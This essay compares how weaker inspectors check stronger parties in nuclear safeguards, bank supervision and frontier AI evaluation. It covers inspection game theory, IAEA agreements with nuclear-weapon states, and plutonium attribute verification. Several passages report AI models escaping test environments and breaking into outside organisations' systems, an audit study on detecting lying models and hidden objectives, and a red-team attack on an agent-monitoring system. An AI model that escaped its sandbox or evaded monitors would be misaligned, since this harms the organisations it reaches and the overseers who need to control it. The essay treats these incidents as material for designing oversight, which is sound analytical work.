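# Inspecting a party more powerful than the inspector: nuclear safeguards, bank supervision and frontier AI

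## Why an inspector can be weaker than the party it inspects

An inspector checks whether another party keeps to a rule, a treaty or a promise. The inspector is often the stronger of the two, as people usually assume. In many countries, a food inspector who finds an immediate danger in a restaurant kitchen can close the restaurant that day. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has less power over an American nuclear reactor. It checks whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use through safeguards, a system of accounting, seals, cameras and visits. It may inspect an American reactor if the US government has put that reactor on a list, but it cannot close one. It can report a breach to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order the same reactor to shut down. An inspector's weakness may therefore come from its position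 relative to the owner, and have little to do with what it inspects or how well it inspects.

Governments and independent evaluators now face this problem with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies know their systems better than any outsider does, have far more money than the people who want to examine them, and in many places can lawfully refuse inspection. Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors have dealt with parties like this for decades.

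### Four kinds of superior power

The simplest reason is that the inspected party may have a legal right to refuse inspection. The United States admits the IAEA under a voluntary-offer agreement, in which a nuclear-weapon state lists the facilities that the agency may choose to inspect. AI developers can often refuse pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its public release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch.

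The inspected party's greater knowledge is harder to see from outside. A bank's traders know which of their positions worry them, but an examiner has to find out. Greater resources are a separate advantage, because an inspector can understand a system well and still lack the staff or computing power to test it.

An inspector can also be weak because the party it inspects is too important to punish. A systemically important bank is so large that its failure, or a harsh penalty on it, could damage the wider economy. Its supervisor might therefore be unwilling to impose a fine large enough to deter it, and the bank knows this. A government that runs its own offices on one developer's models could be similarly reluctant to penalize that developer.

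A party can have one of these powers without the others. A giant bank may have no right to refuse an examiner but be too large to punish effectively. A small AI company might be legally free to refuse all outside testers, even though a single bad report could ruin it.

### Where access breaks down

Access means what the inspector can enter, see, test and ask, and for how long. An inspection can fail at four points. A food inspector has to get into the restaurant (entry), see the dirty fridge and not only the clean one (information), and record and publish what was in it (finding). Then something has to happen to the restaurant as a result (consequence).

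A dispute over inspectors' access can prevent an agreement. In early 1963, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026), the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which required on-site inspections.

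An inspection can fail even when the inspector has access. The inspector may not see the problem. JPMorgan Chase had resident examiners, supervisors' employees who work permanently inside one bank, and they missed the build-up to a very large trading loss. An inspector who sees everything can still fail if the inspected party can suppress the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the results are published. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company block bad results. Finally, reporting a breach may not stop it. IAEA inspectors at an American reactor could see a breach and report it, and the reactor could still keep running.

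### How far into a model an inspector can see

For AI, much of the argument about information concerns how much of a model's inner workings an evaluator can see. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a question into an answer through layers of intermediate values. An evaluator with black-box access can only put in questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, or some of the intermediate values. White-box access covers the weights and all the internal workings.

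*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the problem with stopping at the first level, black-box testing. Evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible questions, so the result depends heavily on how good they are at drawing out the behaviour they are testing for. If they find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may have asked the wrong questions.

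A company that promises "grey-box" access could mean either of two things. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions, with no view of the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts logs, source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which an evaluator may have or lack at any depth, so grey-box access in this sense need not include logs.

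In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether deeper access to a model always improves an audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the target model each auditor saw, how many queries it could make and the auditor's size. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access did when estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. But access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For telling whether a language model was lying, most of the gain from deeper access came from the first step into the model's internals.

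The first two experiments used small models trained for them, and all the auditors learned from examples with known right answers, which an inspector at a real company seldom has. Still, the result gives a weak inspector something to bargain with, since a company that refuses to open its model might agree to more queries. That trade has limits, though. In an earlier auditing game cited by Goyal and her co-authors, a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, and a team with only the ordinary interface did not.

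### When concealment does not pay

The theory of inspection games treats the inspector and the inspected party as two players who each anticipate the other. It began with arms control. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) traces the first such game in the open literature to *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a study for the RAND Corporation. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the work that followed Dresher's, from nuclear material accounting to the auditing of data.

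The basic condition for deterrence is short. Let g be what a party gains by concealing something, p the chance that an inspection happens, d the chance that an inspection detects the concealment, and F the penalty. Concealment does not pay when

p × d × F ≥ g

The left side is the party's expected penalty. Suppose g is 100, F is 400, and an inspection detects concealment half the time, so d = 0.5. Then p × 200 must be at least 100, so the inspector has to come at least half the time (p ≥ 0.5).

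Now suppose everyone knows that the penalty cannot credibly exceed 100, because a larger one would bring down a bank that the economy needs. Then p × 50 must reach 100, which requires p = 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if the inspector came every time, the bank would still gain by concealing. Better detection would barely help, since even with d = 1 and an inspection every time, the expected penalty would only equal the gain.

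Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where an inspector who looks at a ticket can always tell whether it is valid. The chance of a check times the fine should equal the fare. Munich's figures roughly satisfied this condition, and in equilibrium the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before their tickets could be checked. An inspected party that can see the inspector coming lowers its own p, whatever the official rate of inspection.

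The example with the capped penalty implicitly assumes that the party keeps its gain even when the inspector catches it. In Avenhaus's arms-control version, a detected violator loses the gain and suffers the penalty as well. Concealment then brings no expected net gain when p × d × F ≥ (1 − p × d) × g. With F at 100 and d at 0.5, the required p falls from 2 to 1, so inspecting every time is just enough. With F at 400, it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Taking back the gain can therefore partly substitute for a penalty that nobody dares to impose. It is doubtful that anyone could take back an AI developer's gain, because a regulator cannot easily confiscate a few months' lead over a rival or a model whose weights are already public.

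The four kinds of power affect different parts of the condition. The inspected party's right to refuse lowers p, and its superior knowledge lowers d. An inspector short of staff and equipment will struggle to keep either one high, and F is capped when the party is too important to punish. Because the terms multiply, one term near zero can make the product small even when the others are high.

In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an examined control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching any given fault is the product of those two rates, 32 percent, and it rises to about 69 percent over three yearly audits. The book recommends raising the detection rate or choosing the controls better over hiring more auditors. The chance of examining the faulty control and the chance of spotting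 the fault count equally in the product, so that advice depends on automated checks being cheap. The three-year figure also assumes that the audits are independent, but a fault that somebody has hidden well enough to fool one auditor may well fool the next.

Dresher's own game was about timing, and it shows why a party that can count the inspector's visits has an advantage. Suppose an inspector can make only one visit over two periods. The violator gains 1 point if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if it is caught, and the inspector's payoffs are the reverse. If the inspector always visits in the same period, the violator can safely cheat in the other. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016) gives a general solution, which here has the inspector visit in the first period with a probability of one in three. The violator still gains a third of a point on average.

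*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) lets the inspector announce in advance how likely it is to inspect. Von Stengel shows that when the inspector commits itself in this way, the inspected party does best to behave legally as long as inspections remain. But the announcement is believable only if the inspector controls its own timetable, and an inspector that needs permission for each visit doesn't control it.

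Raising the penalty can also do less than expected because inspections cost money and inspectors choose how often to carry them out. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) restates an old result, the "paradox of penalties", in which a larger penalty makes the inspector check less often in equilibrium, while the rate of compliance depends only on the inspector's own payoffs. If a supervisor gains nothing by finding violations, a larger fine may change compliance very little.

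### Why a party lets an inspector in

A party with the right to refuse inspection agrees to it when the benefits, such as reputation, contracts and early warning of trouble, outweigh the delay, the risk of leaks and the chance of a bad finding. The same comparison limits how deep an inspection it will accept.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that black-box testing brings a company a benefit of 10 and a burden of 2. Grey-box testing, which adds access to some of the internals, raises the totals to 12 and 7, and full access raises them to 13 and 15. Left to itself, the company stops at black-box testing, where its net gain is 8. An inspector who can credibly limit the company to a choice between grey-box testing and no testing might get grey-box testing, because the company still gains 5. The company will refuse full access, which would leave it with a net loss of 2.

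An inspector can get more access only if the inspected party's incentives change. A lever is anything that party wants or fears that makes it grant access, such as a government contract open only to companies that accept inspection, or the prospect of a harsher law. The inspector need not control the lever, and may simply arrive when the company badly needs to look trustworthy.

Charnock and colleagues describe what AI developers can gain and lose by accepting inspection. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said afterwards that the incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An inspector who had found the weakness in June would have been very valuable. But a developer may have to disclose an inspector's written findings, as when a federal court made the bank Capital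 One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Voluntary inspection also favors developers who refuse it, because only those who agree are exposed.

A party may refuse inspection for reasons other than guilt. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Iraq was not hiding a weapons programme when it obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections of the years after the Gulf War. It obstructed them because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The paper argues more generally that monitoring must reveal enough to reassure one side without endangering the other, and that sometimes no level of openness does both. Daley sees the same difficulty in AI, where records of how a company uses its chips could confirm that it obeys a limit but also reveal how it trains its models. Better analysis of those records makes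 it easier both to check compliance and to learn the company's training methods.

### Honest mistakes and welcome inspections

The deterrence condition assumes that a party knows what it is hiding. Avenhaus and Krieger explicitly exclude inspections against random accidents, where no adversary is planning anything. Much of what goes wrong at AI companies looks more like an accident. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models, during cybersecurity tests, had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and entered the production systems of three organisations. According to Charnock and colleagues, these incidents at first went undetected. A penalty may make a company more careful in general, but it cannot deter the company from concealing something it has not noticed. A better chance of detection helps in such cases, regardless of who detects the problem.

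Avenhaus shows that when an inspector can raise false alarms, consistent legal behaviour is no longer an equilibrium of the simple inspection game. It becomes one again if the inspector commits in advance to how sensitive its alarm will be.

Avenhaus and Krieger concede that in many applications one can estimate gains and losses only very roughly, or not at all. When IAEA administrators wanted a single detection probability for states with very different incentives, the statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

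The condition for voluntary access includes the benefits of inspection, but only as amounts fixed before the inspector arrives, and a company may not know what an inspection is worth until it has had one. In March 2026 a staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic's chief executive has since committed the company to an ongoing arrangement of that kind.

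## IAEA inspections in the nuclear-weapon states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, lets China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, because all five had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire any. Liou counted 186 of these non-nuclear states in 2022 in *Legally bound*, an IAEA explainer. Each must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it declares all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and the IAEA checks that none of it goes into weapons.

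The IAEA inspects the five nuclear-weapon states differently from the non-nuclear-weapon states because the five never promised to keep their civil uranium and plutonium out of weapons. Strictly, the IAEA had no promise to verify, but the five let it in anyway because of a trade dispute.

### Why the five offered

The U.S. State Department, in its introduction to the American safeguards agreement, traces the inspections to the treaty negotiations of 1967. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to a draft that required safeguards only of non-nuclear states. They expected inspections to disrupt their plants and feared that inspectors with access to buildings and records would learn their industrial secrets, problems their American competitors would not face. Negotiators tried and failed to write safeguards for the nuclear powers into the treaty, and by the end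 of the year the dispute was seriously delaying it.

On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson offered to open all US nuclear activities to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the offers' importance, and the State Department considers them instrumental in persuading the main industrial countries to accept the treaty. French, Soviet and Chinese safeguards agreements took effect in the 1980s.

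The United States was willing to accept a modest burden of inspection because it wanted its allies to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not because the IAEA had any bargaining power of its own. This incentive weakened once the allies had joined. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, but the American agreement with the IAEA took effect only in December 1980.

### How the American agreement works

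Under the 1977 agreement, the process starts with a list of facilities. The United States leaves out any with direct national security significance, and it alone decides which those are. The first list had more than 200 entries, including commercial plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and some facilities belonging to the Department of Energy.

The IAEA, not the United States, then selects facilities from the list, although it must avoid discriminating between American firms in similar positions. A selected facility hands over design information, keeps accounts of its nuclear material and admits inspectors, who check the accounts and take their own measurements. Article 3 requires the IAEA to follow the same procedures that it uses at similar facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states. Without this requirement, the offer would have done little for German or Japanese competitors.

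A protocol to the agreement adds a lighter category, in which a facility supplies design information and accounts but is not routinely inspected. Australia and several other states had wanted every listed facility to meet at least these requirements. The IAEA worried that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff, so the protocol lets it choose which facilities must report.

The United States must consent to each inspector and may later object to one it has already accepted. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work. Inspectors may require only the information they need, and they may have to read a particularly sensitive design on American premises and leave it there.

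The United States can end an inspection by giving notice. To take a selected facility off the list, it tells the IAEA the removal date and what nuclear material is inside, and safeguards on that material stop on that date. In exceptional circumstances it may skip the advance notice. It may also give notice and withdraw material from a facility that stays on the list, and Article 12 does not require a reason. The agreement does not limit what the United States does with the material afterwards.

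The inspectors' technical conclusion for each accounting area is the amount of material unaccounted for, with a margin of error. The IAEA may give specific information to its Board but may not publish it or pass it to other states. It may publish a summary only if the Board decides to and the United States agrees. An inspector could therefore find and record something worrying but be unable to tell the public.

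Each side pays its own expenses, and the IAEA also pays for any extra measurements or samples its inspectors request. If the Board finds a breach, it can call on the United States to correct it and then report to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. But few acts would be a breach. The United States can lawfully move plutonium from a listed store to a weapons plant if it notifies the IAEA first, so the inspectors are in effect checking for unannounced withdrawals.

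### The British agreement

Britain's offer works similarly. The UK puts forward material and facilities in its civil nuclear fuel cycle, and the IAEA selects from them, according to *Voluntary Offer Agreement* by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The only exclusions are for national security. In 1998 the government also promised to withdraw from safeguards only small quantities of material unsuitable for explosives, and to publish the details. The 1977 US agreement contains no such commitment.

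Britain's first agreement, of 1978, was with both the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear community, which ran its own inspections. The European Commission (1979) presented the detailed rules after what it called "lengthy and difficult discussions" between Euratom and the IAEA. It explained that the rules would produce the same practical results as in other member states, though the text was completely different. In June 2018, as Britain prepared to leave Euratom, the government signed a new agreement and protocol directly with the IAEA (UK Government, *Nuclear Safeguards*, 2018).

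Euratom inspections are compulsory. France has told other NPT members that all its facilities holding civil nuclear material are subject to them, so a French plant that the IAEA does not select still has an outside inspector, whereas an unselected American plant has only the national regulator.

### How few facilities the IAEA selects

The following figures for 2024 come from the IAEA's annual report, as cited in Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of disarmament and non-proliferation (2026). They cover facilities that are under safeguards or hold safeguarded material. The last column concerns complementary access, a wider kind of visit under an additional protocol.

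| State | Facilities in 2024 | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | None |
| France | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | Limited |
| Russia | 1 storage facility | None |
| United Kingdom | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage facilities | Limited |
| United States | 1 storage facility | Similar to that in non-nuclear states |

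The table lists ten facilities, while by the IAEA's count its inspectors worked at more than 1,300 facilities and smaller locations worldwide in the same year. None of the more than ninety power reactors in the United States is in the table. For 2022, *Hiroshima Report 2024* (Hiroshima for Global Peace, 2024) lists the same number and types of facility in each of the five states as the table does.

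A single current figure for what the five offer is harder to find. The United States and Britain make all their civil facilities eligible, and the NRC, the American regulator, says more than 200 of its licensed facilities have been placed on the list of eligible facilities over the years. France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024, and the IAEA inspected three of them, in ten visits that took 61 person-days. In its 2024 report, Britain's regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections. The inspection figures come from the French and British authorities because the IAEA does not publish how often it inspects the five.

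The IAEA selects fewer facilities for inspection than the nuclear-weapon states offer, and cost is much of the reason. When governments worked out the details in 1970 and 1971, they realised that the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together. Inspecting every facility offered would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia proposed that the IAEA concentrate full inspections on plants of advanced design and plants that mattered in international competition. The preamble to the American agreement includes a clause against spending more than the agreement's purpose requires.

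At first the IAEA followed this plan fairly closely. In 1981 it chose two American power reactors and a fuel fabrication plant, and until 1988 it replaced them with others about every two years. By the end of 1984 every commercial American plant making fuel for power reactors had been under either full safeguards or the lighter reporting category.

Since then the IAEA's work elsewhere has kept growing. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019) records that the material under safeguards grew by almost 2 percent in a year, to about 213,000 "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one nuclear explosive. An inspector sent to an American reactor is unavailable for a country where a diversion could produce a new nuclear-armed state, so it makes sense for the IAEA to leave most facilities on the American list uninspected.

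### Managed access

Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA inspected its declared facilities. After the programme was discovered, governments negotiated a model additional protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1997. As Liou explains, the protocol gives inspectors short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site and to fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. They can also take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a surface, which may hold traces of enrichment.

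Visits like these could expose secrets that have nothing to do with a violation, so the model protocol allows managed access. A state may cover equipment, put away documents, switch off screens or restrict an inspector's route to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help someone build a weapon. But these measures must not stop the IAEA from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the place holds no undeclared nuclear activity. In a hall of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, the operator could hide the rotor design behind a screen but might still have to let an inspector take a dust sample from the floor.

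The American protocol, which the IAEA published in 2009 as an addendum to *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977*, has a further exception. The United States may refuse access altogether where it would reach activities, places or information of direct national security significance. It may offer managed access to such places, but it does not have to. A non-nuclear state using managed access has to find some way to answer the inspectors' question, whereas the United States can leave the question unanswered. (Weapon plutonium is harder still to inspect, because measuring it can give away the design.)

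The United States went further than the other four nuclear-weapon states and was the first of the five to host a complementary access visit. The Chinese and Russian protocols have no provision for such visits.

According to ONR's guidance, some non-nuclear states again complained during these negotiations that their industries carried a burden that competitors in the five nuclear-weapon states did not necessarily share. The measures that the nuclear powers said they would accept became a key factor in the agreement on the model protocol. Britain, for example, offered measures that would help the IAEA to detect undeclared nuclear work. According to ONR's *Additional Protocol with the IAEA*, Britain's present protocol extends reporting to research and to specified imports and exports. A British export record may reveal a good deal about a customer that has not told the IAEA about its purchase,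 even if it reveals little about Britain.

### What the IAEA concludes

The IAEA's strongest finding, called the broader conclusion, is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in a state. It reached this conclusion for 75 states for 2024. For the five nuclear-weapon states, it concluded only that "nuclear material in selected facilities to which safeguards had been applied" had either stayed in peaceful use or "been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements".

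The second sentence replaces "all" with "selected" and allows for withdrawals, so it would be true whether the plutonium never moved or the government gave notice and removed all of it. In 2022 the IAEA added that no such withdrawals had taken place in France, Russia or the United Kingdom, which suggests that there were some in China or the United States.

The IAEA can reach the broader conclusion only for a state that has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. It compares the state's declarations with inspection results and information from other sources, makes complementary visits where necessary, and resolves any discrepancies. It must find no sign that declared material has been diverted from peaceful use and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*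 (2026), the number of states with the broader conclusion for 2025 was still 75, and the IAEA had not finished evaluating another 63 states that had both instruments in force.

The broader conclusion is still a judgement based on an absence of evidence, and inspectors could miss a well-hidden workshop. But the IAEA withholds the conclusion when inspectors cannot reach enough of the country. It could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine for 2020, and the United States and the European Union blamed Russia's occupation of Crimea and Russian-backed armed groups in the east for blocking access. A closed site in a nuclear-weapon state does not lead the IAEA to withhold its conclusion, because its conclusions about those five states never covered the whole country.

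IAEA inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states can show, for example, that the plutonium in a particular British store matches the accounts and that nobody has secretly removed any. They cannot show how much weapon material the country makes elsewhere or what happened to material after a lawful withdrawal.

The IAEA's wording has moved towards this narrower claim. For 2018 it reported "no indication of the diversion of nuclear material" under safeguards in the five states. For 2024 it reported no sign of "undeclared withdrawal from safeguards", which is closer to what its inspectors can check. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006*, safeguards were then in use in only four of the five states.

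### Are the inspections symbolic?

These inspections are easy to criticise. The state lists the eligible facilities, the IAEA picks a handful of them to inspect, and the state can withdraw material from safeguards whenever it likes. All five states already have nuclear weapons, so the world would learn little about the danger they pose even from a perfect inspection of a civil reactor. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, called again in 2025 for the five to accept comprehensive safeguards.

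Defenders reply that this judges the inspections by a purpose they never had. According to the preamble to the American agreement, the aim was to show non-nuclear states that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. The 1980s selections did this reasonably well, since every American maker of power-reactor fuel was covered for a time by one of the two arrangements. The French and British selections still include enrichment and fuel plants that sell internationally. The present American selection is much harder to defend on these grounds, because it is a single storage facility and takes on very little of the burden that a Japanese reactor operator bears.

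A better argument for the inspections is that the IAEA learned from them. In 1983 the United States added a large centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, to its list of facilities open to inspection, and the IAEA selected it the next month. Centrifuge plants are hard to inspect because the machines are secret and an operator could rearrange them to make weapon-grade uranium. For two years, inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls where the centrifuges stood. This kind of access also became a standard method at plants in states without nuclear weapons. Inspectors had practised it in a country that already had the bomb, where a mistake would not have helped anyone build a first one. The access ended after the Department of Energy cancelled the project in 1985 and the plant came off the list.

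The agreements were later used for something nobody had planned in 1967, safeguarding material that was no longer needed for defence. President Bill Clinton announced in 1993 that the United States would place such material under IAEA safeguards, and it then did so with highly enriched uranium in Tennessee and plutonium in Washington State. The existing US agreement provided much of the legal basis. The agreements also have everyday uses, and Liou points out that when one of the five nuclear-weapon states ships material to a non-nuclear state, the IAEA can check and seal it more efficiently before it leaves.

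The inspections are "symbolic" as a check on the five states' weapons, but the word is too strong for them overall, because they have trained inspectors, tested methods and accounted for some large stocks of plutonium. It is doubtful that they still reassure a competitor in Japan or Germany, at least in the case of the United States.

### Would a binding duty help?

A compulsory agreement would remove the state's control over the list, but it would be hard to get. An amendment to the NPT needs the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty's review conferences work by consensus. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) reports that the latest conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. It attributes the failure largely to a paragraph on Iran. Even the last draft described concluding an additional protocol as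 a state's voluntary, sovereign decision.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a powerful state does accept a binding duty. The convention has been in force since April 1997 and has no privileged class of members. All must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to their weapons sites and parts of their chemical industry. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at almost any site. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection.

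The United States ratified the convention but limited inspectors' powers under it. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 allows the president to deny any inspection that he determines may threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad, a condition the Senate had already attached to ratification. The OPCW normally has samples checked by at least two approved laboratories so that no one has to trust the inspected country's own chemists, but any such analysis of an American sample has to take place in the United States.

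For chemical inspections, the right of refusal had moved from the treaty into domestic law. When the United States takes a reactor off its IAEA list, it uses a right that everyone accepted, but a president who turned away chemical inspectors would be breaking the convention. Other members could say so, though they might not be able to do much more. Critics of the law also warned that other governments would copy it, and a country with something to hide could cite it as a respectable precedent.

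The binding duty produced access that no voluntary nuclear offer has matched. OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction of the declared American stockpile until it was completed in July 2023, and they inspect private chemical plants in the United States. But Congress had ordered most of that stockpile destroyed in 1985, years before the convention existed, so the inspectors were watching something the United States already meant to do. The challenge inspection, designed for a state that does not want to be inspected, was not used in the convention's first 25 years.

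A strong member can also put pressure on the inspectorate. In 2000 the OPCW's members unanimously gave its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a second term. Two years later the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded his removal. Bustani said the real reasons were his independence and his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was considering war. On 22 April 2002 a special conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003 and awarded him damages, but by then his successor had been in office for about a year.

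Such pressure does not always work. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director-general, who had disputed its claims about Iraq's nuclear programme. It found little support and dropped its opposition. Still, any head of an inspectorate who remembered Bustani's removal would have had reason to hesitate before pressing a hard case against Washington.

In the nuclear-weapon states, the problem for IAEA inspectors has been getting into facilities. The government decides which facilities they may choose from and can withdraw one by sending a notice, and the IAEA lacks the budget to inspect most of those it is allowed to enter. Once inside a selected facility, inspectors work much as they would in Japan, which has no nuclear weapons.

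## Checking weapon plutonium without revealing its design

An IAEA inspector at a Japanese plutonium store can measure a container's contents and record the result. In a store of parts from dismantled American or Russian warheads, the same measurement would reveal something of the weapon's design. Neither government would permit that, and the NPT also rules it out. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping other states acquire the bomb, and as Shea points out in *The Trilateral Initiative*, that duty logically covers disclosures to the IAEA.

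From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to solve this problem through the Trilateral Initiative, whose IAEA office Shea ran. They produced a method, a working prototype and most of a legal agreement, but nobody ever applied them.

### What the IAEA would have checked

The United States could still withdraw the 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium it had submitted in 1993 under its voluntary-offer agreement. Under the new arrangement, a state would still choose what to submit, but it could not withdraw the material afterwards and would have to accept inspections.

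The arrangement would also cover material that still had a secret shape or composition. A state could first convert its weapon parts into forms that reveal no secrets, but Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, warned that this could take decades, and that controls on the material would not be very useful by then.

The most ambitious option the three parties considered was for inspectors to follow each warhead from the moment it came off its missile. They settled for much less. The IAEA would accept secret objects containing weapon material without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads. Proving that would have required a reference warhead for comparison, and some way for the IAEA to be sure that the reference was a real warhead.

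The working group also assumed that a state that removed about 1 percent of the monitored stock might change the strategic balance, and used this informally to decide how many containers to measure. If 1 percent of the containers in a large store were empty, an inspector would have to measure about 300, picked at random, for a 95 percent chance of finding an empty one.

### From a sealed container to a green light

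The working group reviewed every measurement method it could find, beginning with those the IAEA uses in non-nuclear states. It concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets to anyone who saw the raw data. Inspectors would therefore see only the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, an approach known as attribute verification.

The parties first have to agree on the questions. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, give three: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the mass of plutonium is above a threshold agreed in advance, probably a different one for each stock. The ratio matters because plutonium-240 builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor and makes the plutonium less suitable for weapons. The thresholds are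 not secret, although the exact ratio and mass in a warhead part may be.

The host then puts the sealed container into a shielded chamber with two kinds of detector. One records the energies of the gamma rays. Each isotope emits them at its own set of energies, so the record shows whether plutonium is present and the ratio of its isotopes. The other counts neutrons that arrive in groups. These come mostly from plutonium-240 atoms splitting on their own, so the count indicates how much plutonium-240 there is.

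A computer needs both results to calculate the total mass of plutonium. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the neutron measurement indicates 36 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma-ray measurement indicates a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06. The container then holds 36 ÷ 0.06 = 600 grams of plutonium-239, or 636 grams of plutonium in total. If the threshold is 500 grams, the container passes.

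The inspector sees only a green light for yes or a red light for no, instead of these numbers. An information barrier, which combines shielding, electronics and procedures, sits between the detectors and the display and blocks everything else. Metal enclosures stop electromagnetic signals from getting in or out. The computers have no hard drives and keep the measurements only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone opens a cabinet during a secret measurement, a watchdog circuit cuts the power and the data are lost.

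The device can also run in an open mode, in which the inspector measures an unclassified sample and sees all the data. Langner and colleagues kept the security circuits separate from the measuring equipment, and that equipment gets no signal showing the current mode. An inspector who has watched the device work properly in open mode therefore has some reason to trust the lights in secure mode.

### The Los Alamos demonstration

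On 16 August 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a device to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The demonstration was formally outside the Trilateral Initiative, although many of the same experts took part. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) lists six attributes, the initiative's three and three more.

| Attribute | Threshold |
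|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Its characteristic gamma-ray peaks stand at least five standard deviations clear of chance |
| Weapons-grade | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 |
| Mass | More than 500 grams |
| Age | Chemically separated before 1 January 1997 |
| Not an oxide | Fails only if both a neutron test and a gamma-ray peak at 871 keV indicate oxide |
| Symmetry | None of eight banks of neutron detectors differs from their average by more than 15 percent |

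The mass threshold revealed nothing classified, because the United States had already declassified the fact that every plutonium pit, the core of a warhead, contains at least 500 grams. The age test could show that the plutonium was not newly made.

The scientists began in open mode with two unclassified samples, a set of plutonium metal plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then measured a real pit in secure mode, and it showed the declared characteristics. The Russians next chose the oxide to be measured again, this time in secure mode, so that they could compare the lights with what they had already seen. The device needed about an hour to determine all six attributes.

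### The problem of double trust

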